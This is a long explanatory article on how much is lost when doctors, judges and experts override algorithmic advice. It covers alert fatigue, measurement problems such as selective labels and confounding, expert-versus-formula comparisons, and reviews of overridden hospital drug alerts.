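# What is lost when clinicians, judges and forecasters override accurate algorithmic advice

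## What a loss from overridden advice is and how it can be measured

A decision aid is any rule, score, alert, statistical model or AI system that advises a person who makes the final decision. Doctors see warnings about risky prescriptions, judges see estimates of the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, and planners see computed forecasts of next month's sales. A person who sees the advice and decides otherwise has overridden it. In many tasks the aid makes fewer errors than the person it advises, so overriding it may lead to a loss of lives, money or liberty.

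In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. That night the hospital gave him 39 antibiotic tablets instead of one, according to UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), an interview with the physician who built a book around the case. The ordering screen had defaulted to milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. The software showed a pop-up alert about the overdose, according to the trade magazine EyeWorld. Colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the US government's patient-safety website. Hours later the boy had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He survived, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong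 in your doctor’s office* (2016).

The case also contains the opposite mistake. According to *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (The Hospitalist, 2016), every physician, pharmacist and nurse involved carried out the order because the electronic record displayed that dose. Somebody rejected a correct warning, but several people also accepted a wrong figure on a screen, so trusting the computer more is not an obvious lesson.

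Losses from overriding are the main argument for deliberately raising people's trust in decision aids. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an algorithm that outperforms physicians must sometimes contradict them, but physicians do not know what to do when it does, so accurate advice is not enough unless it changes their minds when they are wrong. Persuading clinicians to follow the advice prevents harm if most of the advice they override is good, but adds harm if most of it is bad.

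Counting the deaths that followed ignored alarms cannot show how much is lost overall when staff ignore alarms, because the count leaves out the alarms they were right to ignore. A PSNet primer cites a 2011 Boston Globe investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to hospital staff who failed to respond to monitor alarms, but it also holds that clinicians should ignore most of the alerts they see. It describes alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts that forms when most of them are unhelpful, as common, but few studies estimate how many injuries it causes.

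### Overrides, reliance and trust

A person overrides advice only if they saw it and decided otherwise. In *Lucy Phelan*, a coroner's report on a death in an English hospital, Reid (2026) found that alarms signalling a patient's collapse went unheeded for about nine minutes. That was a grave failure, but nothing in the report suggests that anyone considered the warning and rejected it. Logs of dismissed alerts can blur this distinction because they record the same click whether or not the doctor read the alert.

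Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, and overreliance means accepting wrong advice. An override is appropriate if it was right in that case, as judged by expert reviewers or by the later outcome. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show how much harm overrides cause. PSNet summarises data on nearly 340,000 overrides at one institution, where clinicians were almost always right to dismiss duplicate-drug or allergy alerts but mostly wrong to dismiss warnings about kidney function or age.

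Researchers disagree about how to classify reliance on advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers and found that ten classified reliance using only the advice and the final decision. Under that scheme, a person who was already wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong counts as overreliant, although the advice changed nothing. Another ten papers used a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which counts only cases where the person's first decision differed from the advice. It yields two rates: how often people who started wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started right kept their decision despite wrong advice. To compute either rate, an experimenter has to record the person's decision before showing the advice, and ordinary prescribing software does not ask doctors for that first decision.

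Trust is an attitude towards the aid, while reliance is what a person does with a given piece of advice. A nurse may distrust a score but follow it because the ward's protocol requires it, and a doctor may trust the same score but override it for a patient whose history the software lacks. Raees and Papangelis add that people can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, and conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. The distinction matters for policy because a general rise in trust can make people accept more of both the correct and the wrong advice, and whether they end up better off depends on the balance between the two.

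### The size of a loss

That balance has a simple form for a yes/no decision, where rejecting the aid's answer means choosing the other one and exactly one of the two is right. Suppose a person overrides the aid in *n* cases. Let *p* be the share of those cases in which the advice was right, *m* the cost of wrongly rejecting advice, and *f* the cost of wrongly accepting it. In *np* cases the override was a mistake and cost *m*. In the remaining *n*(1 − *p*) cases the override avoided a mistake that would have cost *f*. Subtracting the savings from the costs gives:

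**Net loss from overriding = *n*[*pm* − (1 − *p*)*f*]**

The loss is positive only when *pm* exceeds (1 − *p*)*f*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *f*/(*m* + *f*). If *m* and *f* are equal, the break-even value of *p* is one half. If missing a dangerous drug interaction does ten times as much harm as needlessly withholding the drug, overriding does net harm when the advice is right in more than one in eleven overridden cases. Even if the advice was right in only 5% of the overridden cases, following it would have been better provided that *m* was more than 19 times *f*.

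The choice of *m* and *f* depends partly on values, and the decision-maker may be weighing something the aid leaves out. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in courts, calls this the omitted payoff problem. A sentencing judge ordinarily considers retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending, so a sentence that departs from a risk score need not reflect a bad prediction. An analyst who counts the departure as an error gives the judge's other aims no weight.

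The loss from overriding advice can be much smaller than the aid's overall accuracy suggests. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the aid alone would make 100 errors and a clinician alone would make 200, with every error equally harmful. The clinician sees the advice in every case and overrides it 200 times, including 105 times when the aid was right.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
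| Clinician follows the advice | 795 | 5 | 800 |
| Clinician overrides the advice | 105 | 95 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The clinician is wrong in the 105 cases of underreliance and the 5 cases of overreliance, 110 errors in all. The aid alone would have made 100, so overriding added 10 errors. The formula gives the same result, since *p* is 0.525 and 200 × (0.525 − 0.475) = 10.

The gap between clinician and aid was 100 errors, ten times the loss from overriding the advice. The gap would equal the loss only for a clinician who ignored the advice and went on making 200 errors. This clinician followed the advice often enough, and in the right cases, to avoid 90 of the 100 extra errors. The loss can also exceed the gap. Had the aid been right in 190 of the 200 overridden cases, the clinician would have made 280 errors, more than with no advice, and the loss would have been 180. Even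 if an aid makes fewer errors than the person over all cases, that average does not settle which of them is right where they disagree. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly separate three questions about courts: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge receives its advice. An answer to one does not determine the others.

The example also shows what raising trust could achieve. If the clinician deferred every time, they would make 10 fewer errors. If they could tell which 105 of the 200 disputed recommendations to accept, they would make 105 fewer, leaving only the 5 errors made when clinician and aid agreed. Most of the possible gain comes from telling good advice from bad, because deferring every time would mean getting wrong the 95 disputed cases in which the clinician was right.

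Whether overrides produce a net loss or a net gain can depend on the relative harm of the two kinds of error. If wrongly rejecting advice does three times as much harm as wrongly accepting it, the same 200 overrides produce a net loss of 220 units (3 × 105 − 95). If wrongly accepting advice does three times as much harm, they produce a net gain of 180 units (3 × 95 − 105).

### Three obstacles to measurement

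To find *p* for the formula, a researcher has to know what would have happened had the person followed the advice, which nobody observes. If a doctor prescribes a drug despite a warning and the patient bleeds, the patient might have bled without the drug too, or might have had a stroke without it. The same problem affects advice that people follow. If a team treats a patient because a score predicted deterioration and the patient stays stable, the score may have been wrong or the treatment may have worked. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on causality in evaluating algorithmic aids, criticises the many prediction methods that treat decisions and outcomes as independent when the decision helps to cause the outcome.

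Even a full medical record may not show what would have happened without an override, as a case from Stanford University's children's hospital illustrates. Carspecken, Sharek and colleagues (2013), in *A clinical case of electronic health record drug alert fatigue*, described a two-year-old in intensive care with a recorded allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics. Over a month, staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts for two related drugs that he needed. When a rash worsened, doctors suspected a true reaction to one of the drugs and entered the allergy in the record, but he received that drug for another night because staff were used to dismissing the alert. PSNet's listing of the paper calls that an inappropriate override, but the boy turned out not to be allergic to sulfonamides, as HealthExec's *Study examines negative consequences of EHR alert fatigue* noted. He later died after a fungal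 pneumonia, and Carspecken and colleagues wrote that many factors had complicated his course. Reviewers could classify the override differently depending on whether they went by what staff believed that night or what was learned afterwards, and neither approach could show how the illness would have progressed without it.

Sometimes the decision hides the outcome altogether, which is known as the selective outcomes problem or, in computer science, selective labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives three examples: a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, a court learns whether a defendant offends before trial only if the judge grants release, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring that person. Let *Y*\* be the outcome that release would reveal, and let *Z* be 1 for release and 0 for detention.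 The record holds only *Y* = *ZY*\*, so it contains a zero for every detained defendant, whatever that person would have done if released.

When a judge overrides a bail score, we can observe whether the person reoffends only if the judge releases them. Suppose judges override a score 200 times. In 120 cases they release people the score marked for detention, and 40 of those people reoffend, so the advice was right 40 times. In the other 80 they detain people the score marked for release, so it is unknown whether those people would have reoffended. If all 80 would have, the share of overrides in which the advice was right, *p*, is 40/200, or 0.2. If none would have, *p* is 120/200, or 0.6. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the overrides do net harm when *p* is above 0.5. Since *p* could be on either side of 0.5, we can't tell from these data whether the overrides did more harm than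 good.

Analysts can narrow the range by assuming that the detained would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. The assumption fails if the judge acted on private information, meaning facts that the judge can see and the algorithm cannot, such as the expressions of remorse and gang tattoo that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention. It also fails for defendants whom every judge detains, because no comparable released person exists. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is a common result of experts agreeing with one another. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can recover a single estimate if the recorded facts account for who was released and every kind of defendant had some chance of release. If judges see more than is recorded,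 researchers generally have to settle for a range.

Confounding remains a problem even when every outcome is observed. People choose which advice to override, so the overridden cases differ from the rest. If doctors dismiss a drug warning mainly for very sick patients who need the drug regardless, those patients will fare worse than others even if every override was right. If doctors dismiss it mainly for robust patients who can tolerate the risk, overriding will look safer than it is. Adjusting for age, diagnosis and test results removes part of the difference, but it can't account for what the doctor noticed at the bedside and didn't record, which may be the reason for the override.

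Each kind of study gets round some of these obstacles and runs into others.

| Type of study | Obstacle it handles | How |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of experts with formulas | Confounding | Both judge the same cases, though nobody overrides any advice |
| Chart reviews of drug alerts | Missing counterfactual, by judgement | Reviewers decide whether each override was right |
| Hospital records | Confounding, in part | Researchers adjust for recorded differences between patients |
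| Natural experiments | Selective outcomes and confounding | Near-random assignment sends similar cases to strict and lenient deciders |
| Forecast archives | Missing counterfactual and selective outcomes | The archive keeps both forecasts, and the outcome arrives whichever one people use |
| Randomised trials | Confounding | Chance determines who receives advice |
| Laboratory experiments | All three, in artificial tasks | Researchers know the right answer and control the advice |
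| Logs, surveys and policy changes | Confounding, in part | A change in policy alters behaviour for reasons unrelated to the single case |

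## Comparisons of experts with formulas they never saw

The oldest evidence about accurate advice comes from studies in which the experts received no advice. A researcher asks experts to predict the outcomes of a set of cases, puts the recorded facts about the same cases into a formula, and counts how often each was right. Because the experts and the formula face the same cases, a difference in accuracy can't come from one side having had easier patients or prisoners. But the experts never see the formula's answer, so they can't reject it. The gap in accuracy therefore estimates what an institution would gain by replacing the experts or getting them to follow the formula every time, not what is lost when experts override it.

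In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois parole board on 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, marking each fact 0 or 1 and adding them up. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the results with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. When Burgess's score predicted success on parole, it was right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted failure, it was right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for every man.

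Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered comparisons of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He limited them to questions with a short list of possible answers, where the expert and the formula worked from the same information. "Clinical" meant any informal judgement by a specialist, and "statistical" meant a rule that turns past frequencies into a prediction. The book covers about a dozen studies besides Burgess's work. Recht reports that Meehl, who kept collecting examples throughout his career, found formulas seldom worse than experts and often much better. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl (1996) still concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that formulas were almost invariably as good as experts or better. Meehl nevertheless thought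 clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions.

Later reviews measured the difference in accuracy between experts and formulas. William Grove and four colleagues pooled 136 comparisons from many fields in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). They counted a win only when one method was substantially more accurate, and treated the rest as ties. For *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues searched 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies, which yielded 92 effect sizes, including 48 from the studies that met their strictest criteria.

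Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) studied hiring and university admissions in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, using 25 samples from 17 studies. They measured how strongly predictions correlated with what people later achieved, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They excluded any comparison in which the formula used information that the experts lacked.

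| Review | Comparisons | Average gap | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | Formula about 10% more accurate | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | Formula 13% more accurate | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Kuncel and colleagues | 25 | Correlation with job performance 0.44 for formulas, 0.28 for experts | 24 of 25 | No such category | 1 of 25 |

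The last row looks more lopsided than the others partly because it counts any difference as a win, even 0.70 against 0.69. The formulas' lead also varied with the outcome. For grades, the correlations were 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for experts. For other academic results, such as finishing a degree, they were almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.46. The experts' only win came from a sample of 38 students, where the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula.

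A formula can look better than it is if researchers choose its weights using the same people they then test it on. Kuncel and colleagues corrected their averages for this, and under the strictest correction the formulas' lead over the experts disappeared for two of the five outcomes. Overfitting can't fully explain the lead, though, because in eight of the 25 samples the formula weighted all the scores equally, which required no fitting, and it did better than the experts in all eight.

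### Why simple formulas do better, and the broken leg

Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. An assessor may give a lot of weight to one applicant's work history and little to the next applicant's, or give a confident interview manner more weight than its predictive value justifies. Researchers have separated these faults by fitting an equation to an expert's own past judgements. The equation reproduces the expert's average weights, right or wrong, and applies them identically to every case. Such equations consistently predict better than the experts they imitate, so much of the experts' error must come from inconsistency. Equations with better weights predict even more accurately.

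A little algebra shows how the two faults add up, and what an expert would need in order to beat the formula. Take 100 parole applicants whose recorded facts are identical, and suppose 30 of them will reoffend. The Brier score measures a set of probability forecasts by the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. For a group with identical recorded facts:

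**Brier score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*a* − *q*)² + *v* − 2*c***

Here *q* is the share who reoffend, *a* the average forecast, *v* the variance of the forecasts within the group, and *c* the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which is positive when the people who reoffend get higher forecasts. The term (*a* − *q*)² is the penalty for wrong weights, and *v* is the penalty for treating identical cases differently. A formula that uses only the recorded facts must give everyone in the group the same forecast, so its *v* and *c* are both zero. Recht shows that its best forecast is then *q*, in this case 0.3, which scores 0.21.

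A parole officer who forecasts a 0.5 chance of reoffending for all 100 applicants scores 0.25. An officer who says 0.5 for half of them and 0.1 for the rest also scores 0.25 if those guesses are unrelated to who reoffends, even though the average forecast is exactly right. But if the officer knows something about who will reoffend, and 25 of the 30 reoffenders are among the 50 people given the higher forecast, the score falls to 0.17 and the officer beats the best possible formula.

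Meehl gave a famous example of such private information. A table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table.

Meehl accepted that clinicians can spot broken legs, but said that only a count of their successes and failures could show how often they are right when they think they have found one. If experts are right less often than the table when they say a case is different, he argued, we should ignore the claim.

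The evidence suggests that experts find fewer useful exceptions than they think. In many of the hiring studies, the assessors knew more about the applicants than the formula did and still predicted less well. Kuncel and colleagues also cite research showing that expert judgements usually add little or nothing to the best linear formula based on the same facts. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists treating people who injure themselves predicted which patients would stop, and their confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy. This matters because people usually override advice when they feel sure.

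Recht is more sceptical of the whole tradition, arguing that once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success, the best strategy is by definition a statistical one, so the formula's victory nearly follows from the scoring rule. On this view, we can learn little from the studies about what is owed to the individual, or about aims that nobody recorded. Recht adds that formulas become outdated as populations change, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. The objection limits the kinds of decision to which the results apply, but it does not explain away the results where people want the prediction with the fewest errors, as with a diagnosis.

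### Diagnosis, where the lead mostly disappears

The pattern is weaker in medicine. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, collected 31 studies in which clinicians and a diagnostic rule assessed the same patients for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. They compared the proportion of patients cleared by each side who actually had the disease. This proportion was lower for the rule in 2 of 46 comparisons, similar in 36 and higher in 8. No rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients. In 9 of the 36 similar comparisons, however, the rule cleared more patients, which could spare them further tests.

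Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences arise because rules and clinicians use different thresholds for suspicion. For example, Jeffrey Kline and colleagues (2008) studied 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the lung, 7% of whom had one. Clinicians put 67% of patients in the low-risk group, and 3.0% of those had a clot. A rule that cleared patients only if they had no warning signs cleared 24%, and 1.3% of those had a clot. The rule caught about 140 more clots than the clinicians but left about 3,500 more people needing tests, or roughly 25 extra patients for each extra clot. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan.

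In one respect, these comparisons favoured the clinicians more than Meehl's did. In 33 of the 46, the clinicians had filled in a structured form, often covering the items the rule uses, which may have improved their judgement. In another 5 they could see the rule's result. But 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, and the most common problem probably favoured the rules. The review therefore gives no reason to think that established diagnostic rules generally beat the doctors who use them. If a rule is no better than the doctor, ignoring it may do little harm.

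Scoring experts on yes/no predictions also works poorly in medicine. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality (2024)* points out that accuracy in predicting whether a patient is ill reveals little about accuracy in estimating the probability of illness. A doctor may be right to predict that a patient with a 10% chance of a clot doesn't have one, but still be right to order a scan.

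### The Supreme Court contest and the disputed cases

Lawyers faced a similar test before the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn (2004) predicted every argued case of the term in two ways. Their statistical model, built from 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices, used six facts about a case, including the lower court it came from, the area of law and the type of party bringing the appeal. They also asked 83 legal experts, many of them professors and some former Supreme Court clerks, to predict cases in their own fields, and let them read whatever they liked.

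The model correctly predicted whether the US Supreme Court would affirm or reverse the lower court in 75% of cases. The experts, who had far more information, were right in 59%. The model and the experts were nearly level on the votes of individual justices, at 67% and 68%, but the outcome of the case mattered most to the parties. The result covers a single term of 68 cases, and the court's membership had not changed for eight years, which made past votes an unusually good guide.

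A gap like this puts a limit on who was right where model and expert disagreed. In a yes/no question exactly one of them is right in each disputed case. Let *g* be the formula's lead in accuracy, *d* the share of cases in which they disagree, and *r* the share of those disputed cases in which the formula is right. The formula's lead is the disputed cases it gets right minus those it gets wrong, so *g* = *dr* − *d*(1 − *r*), and therefore:

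***r* = ½ + *g*/(2*d*)**

The model was 75% accurate and the experts 59%. Every disagreement requires an error by one side, so they can have disagreed in at most 66% of cases, the sum of the two error rates (25% and 41%). At that maximum, *r*, the share of disagreements in which the model was right, is about 0.62, and it is higher if they disagreed less often. Where accuracy is equal, as in the many ties that Grove and colleagues counted, *r* is one half, and if both kinds of error are equally bad, following the model or the expert gives equally good results on average.

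*r* describes disagreements between predictions made separately, so it doesn't establish that experts should always defer to the better predictor. Experts who see the advice will drop some of their objections and keep others. Most of their overrides will be right, even though the formula is better overall, if they keep the objections based on a decisive fact the formula lacks, such as a broken leg, but most may be wrong if they keep the ones they merely feel sure about. A blind comparison can't show which objections they would keep.

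*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making (2024)* argues that, regardless of which is more accurate on average, the useful question is often whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm an institution can feasibly use. The self-injury study offers a small test of this. The model was right for 67% of patients and the therapists for 63%, a difference well within chance. When the researchers added the therapists' predictions to the model, its accuracy was 65%, so the predictions seem to have contributed little useful information beyond what the model already had.

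### Bail and heart attacks in the records

Two large studies used real decisions instead of a staged contest, inferring what a judge or doctor predicted from what they did. This makes the setting realistic but brings back the problem of missing outcomes, which a contest avoids.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on bail cases to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. They chose bail partly because the law narrows what judges may consider, so a judge who departs from predicted risk is less likely to be pursuing some other legitimate aim. The data did not show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers addressed much of this problem by relying on two facts: courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others.

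Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 later miss a court date. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 135 do. Now suppose the algorithm detains the 100 defendants it ranks as riskiest among the lenient judge's 900. If 40 of those 100 missed court, 110 missed court dates remain among the 800 still released. The algorithm matches the strict judge's release rate with 25 fewer missed court dates, and the analyst observed every outcome used in the calculation. This method works only for defendants whom some lenient judge released. For those whom even the most lenient judges detain, the researchers had to test different assumptions about what the judges had seen.

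Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that following the algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% without more crime. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to detain low-risk people who faced a serious one. An algorithm trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, as equations fitted to experts do in the older literature.

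Both headline figures are upper limits, since they assume that every judge follows the algorithm's recommendations and that the estimates for people who were never released are roughly right. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) analysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases where such mistakes occur improved on the judges' decisions, but whether it should decide every case depended on the relative weight given to crime and detention.

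The choice of algorithm matters too. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the Public Safety Assessment, a simple point score that many American courts use, with judges working alone. The score wrongly marked more people as risks than the judges did. To get the gains Kleinberg and colleagues simulated, a court would need an algorithm closer to theirs and judges who followed it. The judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' data never saw the algorithm's predictions, unlike the bail judges whose overrides Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

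Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022) examines how emergency doctors decide whom to test when they suspect a heart attack. Doctors can check for a blocked artery by ordering a stress test or threading a catheter into the heart. Both cost money, and the catheter carries risks. The researchers trained a model on hospital records to predict which patients' tests would find a blockage worth treating, then compared its predictions with the doctors' testing decisions.

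Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk, and those tests rarely led to treatment. This over-testing is easier to establish than under-testing, because untested patients have no test results in their records. To look for under-testing, the researchers examined what happened to untested patients afterwards. Those with a high predicted risk went on to have heart attacks and other serious events, and to die, at rates that suggested many should have been tested.

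The doctors might still have known something the model did not, for instance that a patient was too frail for treatment. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the fact that some emergency shifts test more people than others, for reasons unrelated to which patients arrive. High-risk patients who came during high-testing shifts were less likely to die than similar patients who came during low-testing shifts. Low-risk patients gained nothing from the extra tests. These results are much stronger evidence of error than a disagreement between doctor and model, because they show that the other decision would have led to a better outcome.

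Doctors tested some patients too much and others too little, so telling them to test less, or to test more, would correct one kind of mistake and worsen the other. The researchers suggest that doctors work with too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to textbook signs such as chest pain. Good advice could help by identifying the right patients to test. The doctors had no such advice, so the study measures the room for improvement but does not show how much of it a risk score on the screen would achieve.

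### AI and physicians in 2026

Most formulas in the older comparisons needed someone to turn the patient into a short list of numbers, but current AI systems can ask their own questions. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors that questions a patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that, in step-by-step simulations of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

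The system's lead depends heavily on what the physicians may use. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that without reference materials they were right in only 22% of the hard cases. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, a version that Microsoft described in 2025 scored 85%, against 19.9% for 21 generalists who could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The system's score hardly changed between the two studies, but its advantage fell from more than four times the physicians' accuracy to a little over twice. In a hospital, specialists or whole teams would normally handle cases this hard, and neither took part in the comparison.

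Still, with the AI right in 83% of cases and the physicians in 36%, the AI must have been right and the physician wrong in at least 47 of every 100 cases, and the reverse can have happened in at most 17. A generalist who saw the system's diagnoses and always preferred their own would give up many correct diagnoses. This comparison doesn't show whether real physicians would do that, but experiments that give physicians a language model's help address the question directly.

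Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that much of the accuracy of Microsoft's diagnostic system comes from the underlying language models, and that Microsoft got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Google and OpenAI also reported in 2026 that their systems could match or outperform doctors, in Google's case on simulated tasks of managing a disease over time. Simulated cases have a known answer, which solves the problem of missing outcomes, but no patient gets better or worse. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes the same point about patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will involve real patients.

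## Chart reviews of overridden drug alerts

Unlike the experts in those contests, doctors who prescribe on a computer see its advice and reject it many times a day. The software logs each rejection, so researchers can check the patient's chart and judge whether the prescriber was right. Drug alerts suit this method because a pharmacist can check most of them against a guideline about a dose, an allergy or a pair of medicines. A warning that a patient may be developing sepsis is much harder to check.

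### How a drug alert fires

When a prescriber enters an order, the software checks the drug against the patient's record, including details such as allergies, other medicines, age and kidney tests. The rules often come from a commercial database. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes three kinds of match that trigger an allergy alert at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. In a definite match, the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug itself. In a probable match, the two drugs belong to the same class, as when a doctor orders codeine for someone with a recorded morphine allergy. In a possible match, the drugs need only share an allergen group, so an allergy to the antibiotic Bactrim can trigger an alert for furosemide, a diuretic.

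The alert halts the order until the prescriber either accepts the warning or overrides it and picks a reason from a list. Some hospitals require a reason only for certain types of alert.

A prescriber who overrides an alert may still act on the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that prescribers most often explained overrides by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A doctor who prescribes two drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and then orders daily heart tracings, has followed part of the advice. The log shows the same override for a doctor who picks "will monitor" to close the window and orders no tracing. Poly and colleagues point out that the logs do not confirm that the monitoring took place.

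### How reviewers judge an override

Reviewers first write down when it is acceptable to override each type of alert. They base these criteria on guidelines and clinical experience, and revise them until the group agrees. Two reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, then independently apply the criteria to each chart, and a third person settles any disagreement they cannot resolve. In some studies, the reviewers also check later entries in the chart to see whether the patient suffered an adverse drug event, an injury caused by the use of a medicine.

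Reviewers usually agree with each other, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that reviewers apply their criteria consistently, but the criteria may still be wrong. If a doctor had a good reason for an override and did not write it down, two careful pharmacists will both mark it as inappropriate.

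Reviewers who call an override appropriate are judging the decision, not its outcome. Some patients are harmed after an override that reviewers approve, and most are not harmed even when reviewers consider the override inappropriate. Reviewers rely on this judgment because they cannot observe how the patient would have fared on a different drug.

### Six intensive care units in Boston

In the review by Poly and colleagues, the most detailed evidence on harm comes from a 2018 study led by Adrian Wong at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Between July 2016 and April 2017, staff in six intensive care units received 24,231 software alerts about doses, allergies, drug interactions, old age and poor kidney function, and overrode 88.5% of them.

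The researchers reviewed only 2,448 of these overrides, from 712 patient stays. They used a six-month pilot to pick out alerts that were common or potentially serious. Two clinical pharmacists judged each override, considering factors such as whether the patient was receiving only comfort care, had taken the drug at home without trouble, or already had an abnormal heart tracing. They approved 81.6% of the overrides and agreed with each other in 92.1% of cases (kappa 0.89).

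Patients received the drug after only 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides, so a logged override does not always expose a patient to the risk. For those 1,636, one reviewer summarised the chart, and two others decided whether the drug had injured the patient, without knowing whether the pharmacists had approved the override. They found an event after 56 of the overrides. The published rates are 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

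After adjusting for age, sex and a score of organ failure, the researchers reported that the odds of an event (the number of overrides with an event divided by the number without) were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override. Patients with inappropriately overridden alerts also spent 2.25 days longer in intensive care. The longer stay is weak evidence of harm, because patients who stay longer for any reason receive more drugs and set off more alerts.

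Results varied widely with the type of alert:

| Alert type | Share overridden | Overrides studied | Judged appropriate | Events per 100, inappropriate | Events per 100, appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 1,806 | 82.0% | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 303 | 87.5% | 30.8 | 0 |
| Allergy | 83.6% | 277 | 83.4% | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 41 | 43.9% | 17.6 | 11.1 |
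| Old age | 2.3% | 21 | 14.3% | 11.1 | 0 |

Staff overrode kidney alerts most often and were usually right to do so. Half of the kidney overrides studied were for potassium or magnesium, which doctors in intensive care routinely replace, and many others involved patients whose kidneys were recovering. Staff almost always accepted the old-age alerts, and reviewers usually disapproved of the overrides. The alerts that staff overrode more often were therefore also the ones they were more often right to override, although the old-age figure rests on 21 cases.

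Many of the other alerts that staff rightly dismissed had simple causes. When a doctor switched a patient from one blood thinner to another, the software still listed the old one as active and warned against combining them. Paracetamol (acetaminophen) accounted for 99 of the 248 overrides in which the drug exactly matched a recorded allergy. In 89 of those 99, the recorded allergy was to a product that combined paracetamol with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone.

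### What lies under the sixfold figure

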